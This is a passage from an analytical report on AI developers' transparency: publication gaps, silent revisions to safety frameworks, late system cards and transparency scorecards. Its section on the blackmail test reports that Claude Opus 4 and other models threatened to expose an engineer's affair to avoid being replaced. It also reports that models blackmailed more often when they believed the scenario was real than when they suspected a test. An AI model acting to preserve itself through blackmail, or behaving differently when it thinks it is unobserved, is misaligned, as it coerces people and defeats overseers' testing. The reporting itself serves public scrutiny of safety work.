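The article does not establish how many employees hold these views, and people with serious doubts are probably more willing to talk to reporters than people without them. The employees might have stayed anonymous out of fear after the October dismissals, but staff of large companies rarely criticise their employers by name anyway.

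A company that uses its most dangerous model only internally may never publish a system card for it. Outsiders would then depend even more on what employees are allowed or willing to say.

### Which safety subjects company researchers publish on

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure whether company research as a whole avoids awkward subjects, which individual disputes cannot show. They work on a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories, based on titles and abstracts.

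The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half the credit. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety research was on testing and on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Most of this research examines models before release. Strauss and colleagues report that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias.

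They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that arise when people use the products. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The percentages in this table are shares of each group's papers on generative AI.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
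| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Influence on users, including flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The companies published proportionately much less than the universities on medicine and misinformation, but about the same on influence over users. Neither group's papers on influence dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with a chatbot. This was a serious gap in both groups' research, because ChatGPT users' emotional dependence became a public scandal soon after the study period ended.

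The method has weaknesses. A keyword search misses any paper that describes a risk in other words, and some of the counts are so small that a few missed papers would change the comparison. The researchers did not include papers from Meta's website or system cards, where developers publish many of their results on persuasion and misuse. Above all, a count of published papers cannot show whether a company never studied a subject or studied it and kept the work private.

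### Commercial and reputational motives

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to commercial incentives, and partly to a belief among AI researchers that future catastrophes deserve the most attention. They also say that companies have "economic and reputational incentives" to play down the risks of their products. Their figures do not test these explanations against each other, but the row on accuracy provides some evidence. Company researchers published on accuracy at about twice the academics' rate, even though invented facts embarrass AI companies and have led to lawsuits. A company concerned only with its image would avoid the subject, but customers want accurate answers, which gives companies a commercial reason to study it.

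Commercial focus can also explain why safety researchers lose influence without anyone trying to hide their findings. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how executives support safety teams for a while, lose enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut the teams' funding. Publishing also takes time that researchers could spend on the next model.

The commercial explanation accounts less well for changes to papers that researchers have already written. Google's ordinary review already covered trade secrets, so the cuts that Reuters described in 2020 probably served some other purpose. Removing YouTube's name from a paper on recommendation systems would have hidden little from competitors but made the paper less useful to a reporter or regulator looking into YouTube.

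Concerns about competition and reputation are hard to separate in practice, because a bad reputation reduces sales and may bring regulation. But a company worried about competitors would withhold a successful safety technique that others could copy and have little reason to play down its own product's faults, while one worried about its image would publish the technique and play down the faults. Google DeepMind's embargo fits a concern about competitors, and Google's 2020 edits fit a concern about image. The complaints about publication at OpenAI also fit a concern about image better, since Kokotajlo blamed communications and lobbying staff and the economists' findings concerned harm to society, but these complaints remain allegations.

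## Safety frameworks: changes that developers did not announce

A developer can stop a paper before anyone outside the company sees it, but it has less control over a published safety framework, because outsiders already have the text and can hold the company to it. The developer can still rewrite the framework. All twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 included a policy on updating them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Updates are reasonable, since the technology has changed a great deal since Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, but they can remove a promise from a long document without outsiders noticing.

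The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, logs changes to AI companies' policies on its Watchtower website, including changes the companies did not announce. In March 2025 it reported that Anthropic had deleted from its website the voluntary safety commitments it had made in 2023 at the Biden administration's request, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour the commitments.

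If so, Anthropic changed only what it displayed. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues raise the same possibility in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public document, or do the opposite. Unless it publishes and explains its changes, outsiders have trouble telling whether it has learned something or weakened its promises.

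Working out how common unannounced edits are requires a count of announced edits as well as a log of unannounced ones. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute counted the announced edits in September 2026.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Zhu also collected the changelogs, announcements and redlines (copies with every edit marked) that developers had published to explain their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions in detail.

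The study's unit is a commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Simple rewording does not count as a change. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment, such as which models or risks it covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act, including any outsiders;
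- how strongly it binds the developer, for example "may" in place of "will";
- what the developer will disclose, and to whom;
- what the developer must do after a given result.

Zhu classified each material change as a strengthening, a weakening, a removal, a move to another document or an addition. If a change was both a strengthening and a weakening, Zhu counted it as a weakening.

In the last step, a change counted as announced if someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partly announced if the explanation mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it, and as silent otherwise.

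Microsoft's 2026 revision contains a typical partly announced change. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "[a]djusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying whether the discussions would be more or less frequent.

The silent revision rate has two forms:

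strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 31% if they are not (the lenient rate).

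### What the developers changed

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which developers did not announce 64% by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. The last column of the table shows the proportion of changes, excluding new commitments, that weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved |
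|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, first to second version (2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, first version to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
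| OpenAI, Beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 88 | No explanation | No explanation | 65% |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. That figure can give too bleak an impression because it excludes the 173 new commitments that developers added, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these are included, the share falls to 48% of all material changes.

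Developers were less open about changes that weakened their commitments. On the strict measure, they did not announce 70% of these changes (including removals and moves), compared with 52% of changes that strengthened commitments.

xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for it and left it out of the average. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64% to 71%.

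Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, which show every edit, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions (Zhu gives the total as seven, but the paper lists eight). Zhu left these five out of the average because their edits are all visible, so Anthropic's figures in the table come only from revisions without a redline. In its version history, Anthropic calls version 3.0, the largest revision, a "comprehensive rewrite" and provides no redline for it. A redline might have had marks on nearly every line and helped nobody, but Anthropic could still have listed the changes.

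Anthropic described the next revision, version 3.1, as two minor clarifications plus some smaller edits "for style and clarity". Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the framework. One of the five affected which internal models Anthropic must cover in its Risk Reports, its regular public assessments of the dangers its models pose. This change appeared in the redline but in neither written summary.

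Longer explanations were not noticeably more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and had the lowest strict rate. Zhu found that the rate tended to fall as the number of separately listed changes rose. This is weak evidence because it comes from only eight revisions, and the relationship nearly disappears when the number of listed items is divided by the number of material changes.

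### Wording that disappeared

In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Version 2, published in April 2025, has only an optional clause on third-party evaluation. OpenAI's changelog lists twelve changes, but not this one. The promise mattered because outside evaluators such as METR usually depend on a developer's invitation.

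Google DeepMind changed the wording of a danger threshold between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could speed up AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" instead. The doubling was only an example, but the old wording fixed a baseline that outsiders could measure against, and the new wording lets Google DeepMind choose the baseline. The company announced the revision under the heading "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework" and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counted this wording change as partly announced. The company fully announced three of the seven strengthenings in that revision but none of the 17 weakenings.

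Anthropic loosened its best-known promise in two stages. In 2023 it committed to pausing development or delaying releases whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. A year later, in version 2.0 of its framework, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation. A narrower promise to pause training remained until version 3.0, when Anthropic removed it and explained at length why it was giving up such commitments.

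By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its safety framework with a different file also labelled 1.1. The original covered models that would "match or exceed" the most capable ones available, but the replacement left out "match or". Developers had replaced eight other files in the same way, but Zhu judged the differences in those to be immaterial.

### How far to trust the figures

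Zhu designed the coding rules, knew what the study was meant to test, and made the final decisions on coding. No other person coded the changes independently. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass and did all the independent checks. This is awkward because Anthropic is one of the companies studied, though nothing in the results suggests favouritism.

The models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, two of the models scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

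The lenient rate was sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many of them from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to quote. However, the strict rate was 49% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it.

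Nobody has made a similar count for other industries. Airlines or drug companies might explain changes to their safety policies just as poorly, so it is impossible to say whether 64% is unusually high.

### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Zhu used the results to compare two theories of why organisations leave things out. One, structural secrecy, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Vaughan argued that in a large organisation with many specialists, no one sees all of its departures from its own standards. Similarly, the people who write a changelog know which changes they meant to make and may overlook the rest. On this theory, changelogs would have gaps, but there would be no reason for them to omit changes that weaken a framework more often than changes that strengthen it.

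Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, and Nils Brunsson developed a related idea in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). On this view, organisations adopt formal policies partly to win outsiders' approval, while other pressures shape their everyday work. Such an organisation would publicise a new safeguard but say little about loosening an earlier promise.

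The difference between 70% and 52% favours decoupling, and weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one of the seven, the difference was only two percentage points, and several revisions contained very few strengthenings. Zhu's significance test also assumes the changes are independent, although many come from the same document and the same explanation.

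The difference nearly vanishes on the lenient measure, by which developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely unmentioned. But they were more likely to mention weakenings only vaguely. Zhu counted 37% of weakenings as partly announced, compared with 22% of strengthenings.

Such vagueness could be deliberate, but developers may also be vague without meaning to mislead anyone. Zhu suggests that the people who write a changelog may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. One large decision, such as giving up unilateral pauses, might also remove many smaller clauses that depended on the old commitment, and a summary might explain the decision without listing the clauses. Zhu's method compares a framework with the developer's explanation of it, but a full test of decoupling would compare the framework with what the company does.

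Any claim that developers hid these changes to protect their image is therefore only an inference, and Zhu does not make it.

### The reasons developers gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for version 3.0. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the science of testing was not good enough. Second, governments had been slow to act, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

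In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if competitors did not make similar promises.

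Karnofsky also gave the less flattering reason that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

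These explanations point to competition more than to reputation. Anthropic drew attention to its most embarrassing change, while the unannounced changes were mostly smaller, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. If reputation alone had decided what to announce, Anthropic would have hidden the change to its pause promise first. But many people were watching that promise, so exposure was almost certain and Anthropic had little to gain from silence, whereas few outsiders would have noticed that the list was gone.

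OpenAI was also open about some unpopular changes. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would deal with the risk of persuasive AI under other policies. It also said that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The company presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most serious risks. Meta also stated one weakening plainly in its changelog, which recorded that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

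An announced change can still weaken a framework significantly. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, it no longer required them to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic published a redline and described the revision as minor.

### Changes that leave the text alone

A developer can also change a commitment in practice by reinterpreting it, which would not appear in any changelog or redline. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that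 could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. No independent body existed to settle the question before the release.

xAI first reinterpreted a limit and later removed it. In August 2025 it undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, on the ground that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In its revision of June 2026, as Zhu found, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. It published no explanation, so there is no stated reason to weigh.

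Some developers have more than one framework, which makes changes harder to follow. Shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who writes as a critic, considers this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic rewrote the policy two months later, some of its commitments on security audits remained only in the compliance framework, and Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite did not mention this. The compliance framework has its own changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

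Anthropic keeps better records of some other changes. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report. When it completes or substantially alters a goal in its safety roadmap, it moves the original wording to a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It also plans to publish a new policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

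Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its Astra model had shown the need for a broader approach. It said it intended to involve outside organisations and share more of what it learned, but did not say whether it would list each commitment it changed.

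## Safety test reports: alarming results, late reports and missing ones

In 2025 Anthropic published a system card that led to frightening headlines around the world. That year, Google and xAI each released a leading model weeks before publishing its system card, and OpenAI released a model with no card at all.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one test described in its system card, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

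The researchers designed the test to leave the model few options besides blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it tended to use milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. Most headlines left these conditions out. The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and readers had to open the article to learn that the company and the engineer were invented.

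A month later, Anthropic's researchers published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. The researchers knew of no such case in real use. Claude used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may therefore look safer than it is.

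The second study showed that the fault was common to many models. This was useful, and it also suited Anthropic, because the earlier headlines had named only Claude. The first developer to test for a common fault and publish the result suffers most of the embarrassment, while its competitors can wait for someone else to test their models.

### When a warning is believable

Economists call a statement or action a costly signal if it is too hard to fake. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can treat a degree as evidence of an applicant's ability if less able people would find it too hard to be worth getting.

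The same reasoning applies to a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell. Suppose the publicity from this claim is worth $50 million, and withholding the model means giving up $100 million in profit. A company with an ordinary model would lose $50 million overall by bluffing. A company with a dangerous model would also avoid perhaps $80 million in lawsuits and other damage, so it would gain $30 million overall. Outsiders can therefore believe the claim if the company actually withholds its model.

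But if the company has too few chips to serve many customers, withholding an ordinary model might cost it only $30 million, and a bluff would then gain it $20 million. The signal's credibility depends on how much money the company gives up by withholding the model, which outsiders usually have to estimate.

Anthropic's blackmail report involved a smaller sacrifice, because the company put Claude Opus 4 on sale the same day. If the report risked frightening customers, it is good evidence that Anthropic will publish unflattering results. It is weaker evidence if customers took the story as proof of a powerful model, because Anthropic then had little to lose. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, so the headlines can't have done it much harm, but demand for its coding tools could explain the growth whether the headlines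 helped or hurt.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. The model could find previously unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human guidance. It had found thousands of these flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

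The index also cites a cost of under $50 for a run. Anthropic gave that figure for the one run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and warned that the figure made sense only in hindsight. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

Anthropic let about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 other organisations use the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and would charge them after that. It also published a system card, although the public could not use the model.

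This warning cost Anthropic more than its others had, because the company gave up general sales of its strongest model. The loss was smaller than it looked, since Anthropic could still charge its partners, who included some of the largest buyers of AI, and a model this expensive to run would have had fewer ordinary customers. Outside evidence supported the warning more than the lost sales did. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that month and found it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network, though the network was weakly defended.

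Alarming capabilities later led to government restrictions that Anthropic may not have expected. In June the company released Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. The government later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners". OpenAI had presented its model less dramatically, so a quieter announcement in April might not have prevented the order against Anthropic.

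### Whether fear is a sales pitch

Critics accuse Anthropic of using fear to advertise its models' power and to obtain rules that suit it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Anthropic was scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. After the Mythos announcement, Sam Altman called the company's approach "fear-based marketing".

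Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported a California safety law that exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but it does not address LeCun's objection, because the law still covers large companies that release open models.

The order to suspend Fable 5 also counts against the accusation about regulation, since one of the government's first strong measures targeted Anthropic itself. But a company can lobby for one kind of rule and get another. None of these critics has produced an internal document showing that Anthropic exaggerated a danger to win customers or influence laws, so the motive remains an allegation. LeCun and Altman also worked for Anthropic's competitors.

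A warning can be good marketing and still be true, so it is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check it and act on it. The partners who received Mythos Preview could look for the flaws and repair them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The public could do much less about the blackmail result, though other developers could run the test on their own models.

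### The case for a calmer tone

In an April 2026 interview with the San Francisco Standard, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, objected to how the industry talks about AI. He called some of what people were saying "not necessarily responsible" and warned that it had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reports that a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home the week before, and that police found a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. In a recent NBC News poll, 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

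Lehane criticised both the "doomers" and people who promise everyone a life of leisure in a beachside home. He wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for families and society. Some evidence supports his doubts about extreme forecasts. Angelo cites a survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations.

Amodei had already argued the opposite in May 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and said that the people who build it have a duty to be honest about what is coming. The experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index complained, unlike Lehane, that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring than their companies' conduct justified.

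Lehane was talking mainly about predictions, which can be irresponsible if the evidence for them is poor. A test result records something that happened, and the way to handle a frightening one is to explain the test conditions clearly. If communications staff applied his advice to system cards, they might soften results that people need to know. OpenAI's own message also varied. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, endorsed keeping open the option of slowing or pausing development if other leading developers did the same.

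### Reports that came late or not at all

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with a fuller version on 28 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None at the time |

Google said it would publish a full report once Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally available, but people could already use the "experimental" version. The first report was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it included too little information about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including the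 UK AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

OpenAI's explanation makes some sense, because a model with few new capabilities may add little risk. But it left OpenAI to decide which models needed a report. In May, OpenAI put some test results for GPT-4.1 on a new website. The finding that the model would resort to blackmail in 80% of runs came from Anthropic's study in June.

xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results with the model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. They had a competitive interest in doing so, and their own employers' records were mixed.

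In all three cases, we can only infer that concern for reputation played a part. Staff may have been short of time, and competition gives companies a reason to release a model before its safety report is ready. Still, companies have an incentive to delay, because a model gets the most attention from reporters and customers on the day it comes out, and bad results published weeks later will do less damage. A late report therefore carries less risk for the company than a prompt one, which makes it weaker evidence of candour.

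Dye's model suggests that xAI's silence should have looked the worst, because outsiders knew that test results existed. But the penalty was mostly criticism from specialists, who already had a low opinion of xAI's safety work, and users had little reason to notice.

By the end of 2025, all three companies had published safety reports alongside newer flagship models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Complaints then shifted to what the reports contained. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers rated OpenAI strongest on risk assessment and said it ran the broadest range of tests. They found Google DeepMind's model cards slightly less detailed than those of its two main competitors. They also found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

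OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". A report can therefore come out in time for the public release but after people inside the company have started using the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

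The average company score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stricter marking explains part of the fall since 2024, as 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies had also stopped disclosing some information, and the share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website.

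Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had both tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Google, Meta and xAI had not done both. The researchers suggest that companies publish more about capabilities because good scores sell products, while reports of risks may lead to lawsuits.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the wide differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressures.

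### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades safety practices more broadly. Its July 2026 assessment covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not all of them graded every area, and each could choose how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, on the American scale from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

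| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | B- | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D | C- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D- | D- |
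| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of the change may be due to the index's new indicators on safety incidents and military work. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The reviewers mainly complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause development.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Press coverage adds to that pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments and reported which companies had moved up or down. Such pressure works only on companies that care about their grade. In the institute's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) called it "a win for transparency" that five companies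 had answered the survey. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI did not.

### Why a scorecard can reward paperwork

Suppose two developers each publish the results of ten safety tests with a new model. The first uses difficult tests and reports two serious failures, while the second uses easy tests and reports none. A rating based only on whether developers publish their results gives both the same score. But the press writes about the first developer's failures, so the second ends up with a better reputation by using tests that taught it less about its model.

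The Transparency Index has this weakness by design, because it measures disclosure and not safety. Publishing a risk evaluation on time earns one point out of 100, the same as naming the company that supplied the computers. The score also depends on which model is assessed. The index assessed OpenAI on o3, which came out with a system card, so OpenAI did not lose that point for releasing GPT-4.1 without one two days earlier.

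The AI Safety Index gives experts more room to judge what a document contains, and its reviewers have sometimes rewarded companies for disclosing bad news. They praised Alibaba for openly reporting its models' tendency to misbehave. But one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and others concern signing voluntary commitments. The institute also acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that hid an incident could therefore receive a higher grade than one that disclosed the same incident.

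A published safety report can contain little specific information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had something about safety, but the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing observed failures. More popular models did not have noticeably fuller safety documentation, so users do not seem to reward it. The researchers measured fullness by counting keywords, which cannot distinguish a careful account from a vague one.

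Even detailed results can be hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published test results, covering general abilities as well as safety, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Developers' own reports were worse than outsiders'. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had, their scores often differed by more than 5%.

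Another approach is to test the models instead of assessing the documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes attempts to trick models into complying. A developer cannot raise its score by publishing more pages, though it could train a model to do well on the four public tests that make up most of the index. The index covers only models that outsiders can use, and only one kind of behaviour, so it would not have detected the willingness to blackmail that Anthropic reported.

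## Laws, audits and shareholder suits that limit the choice to stay silent

In 2025 a developer could release a leading AI model without a safety report and face little more than criticism. A California law has required such reports since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Developers that sell shares to the public also take on duties to their investors.

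### What developers must report

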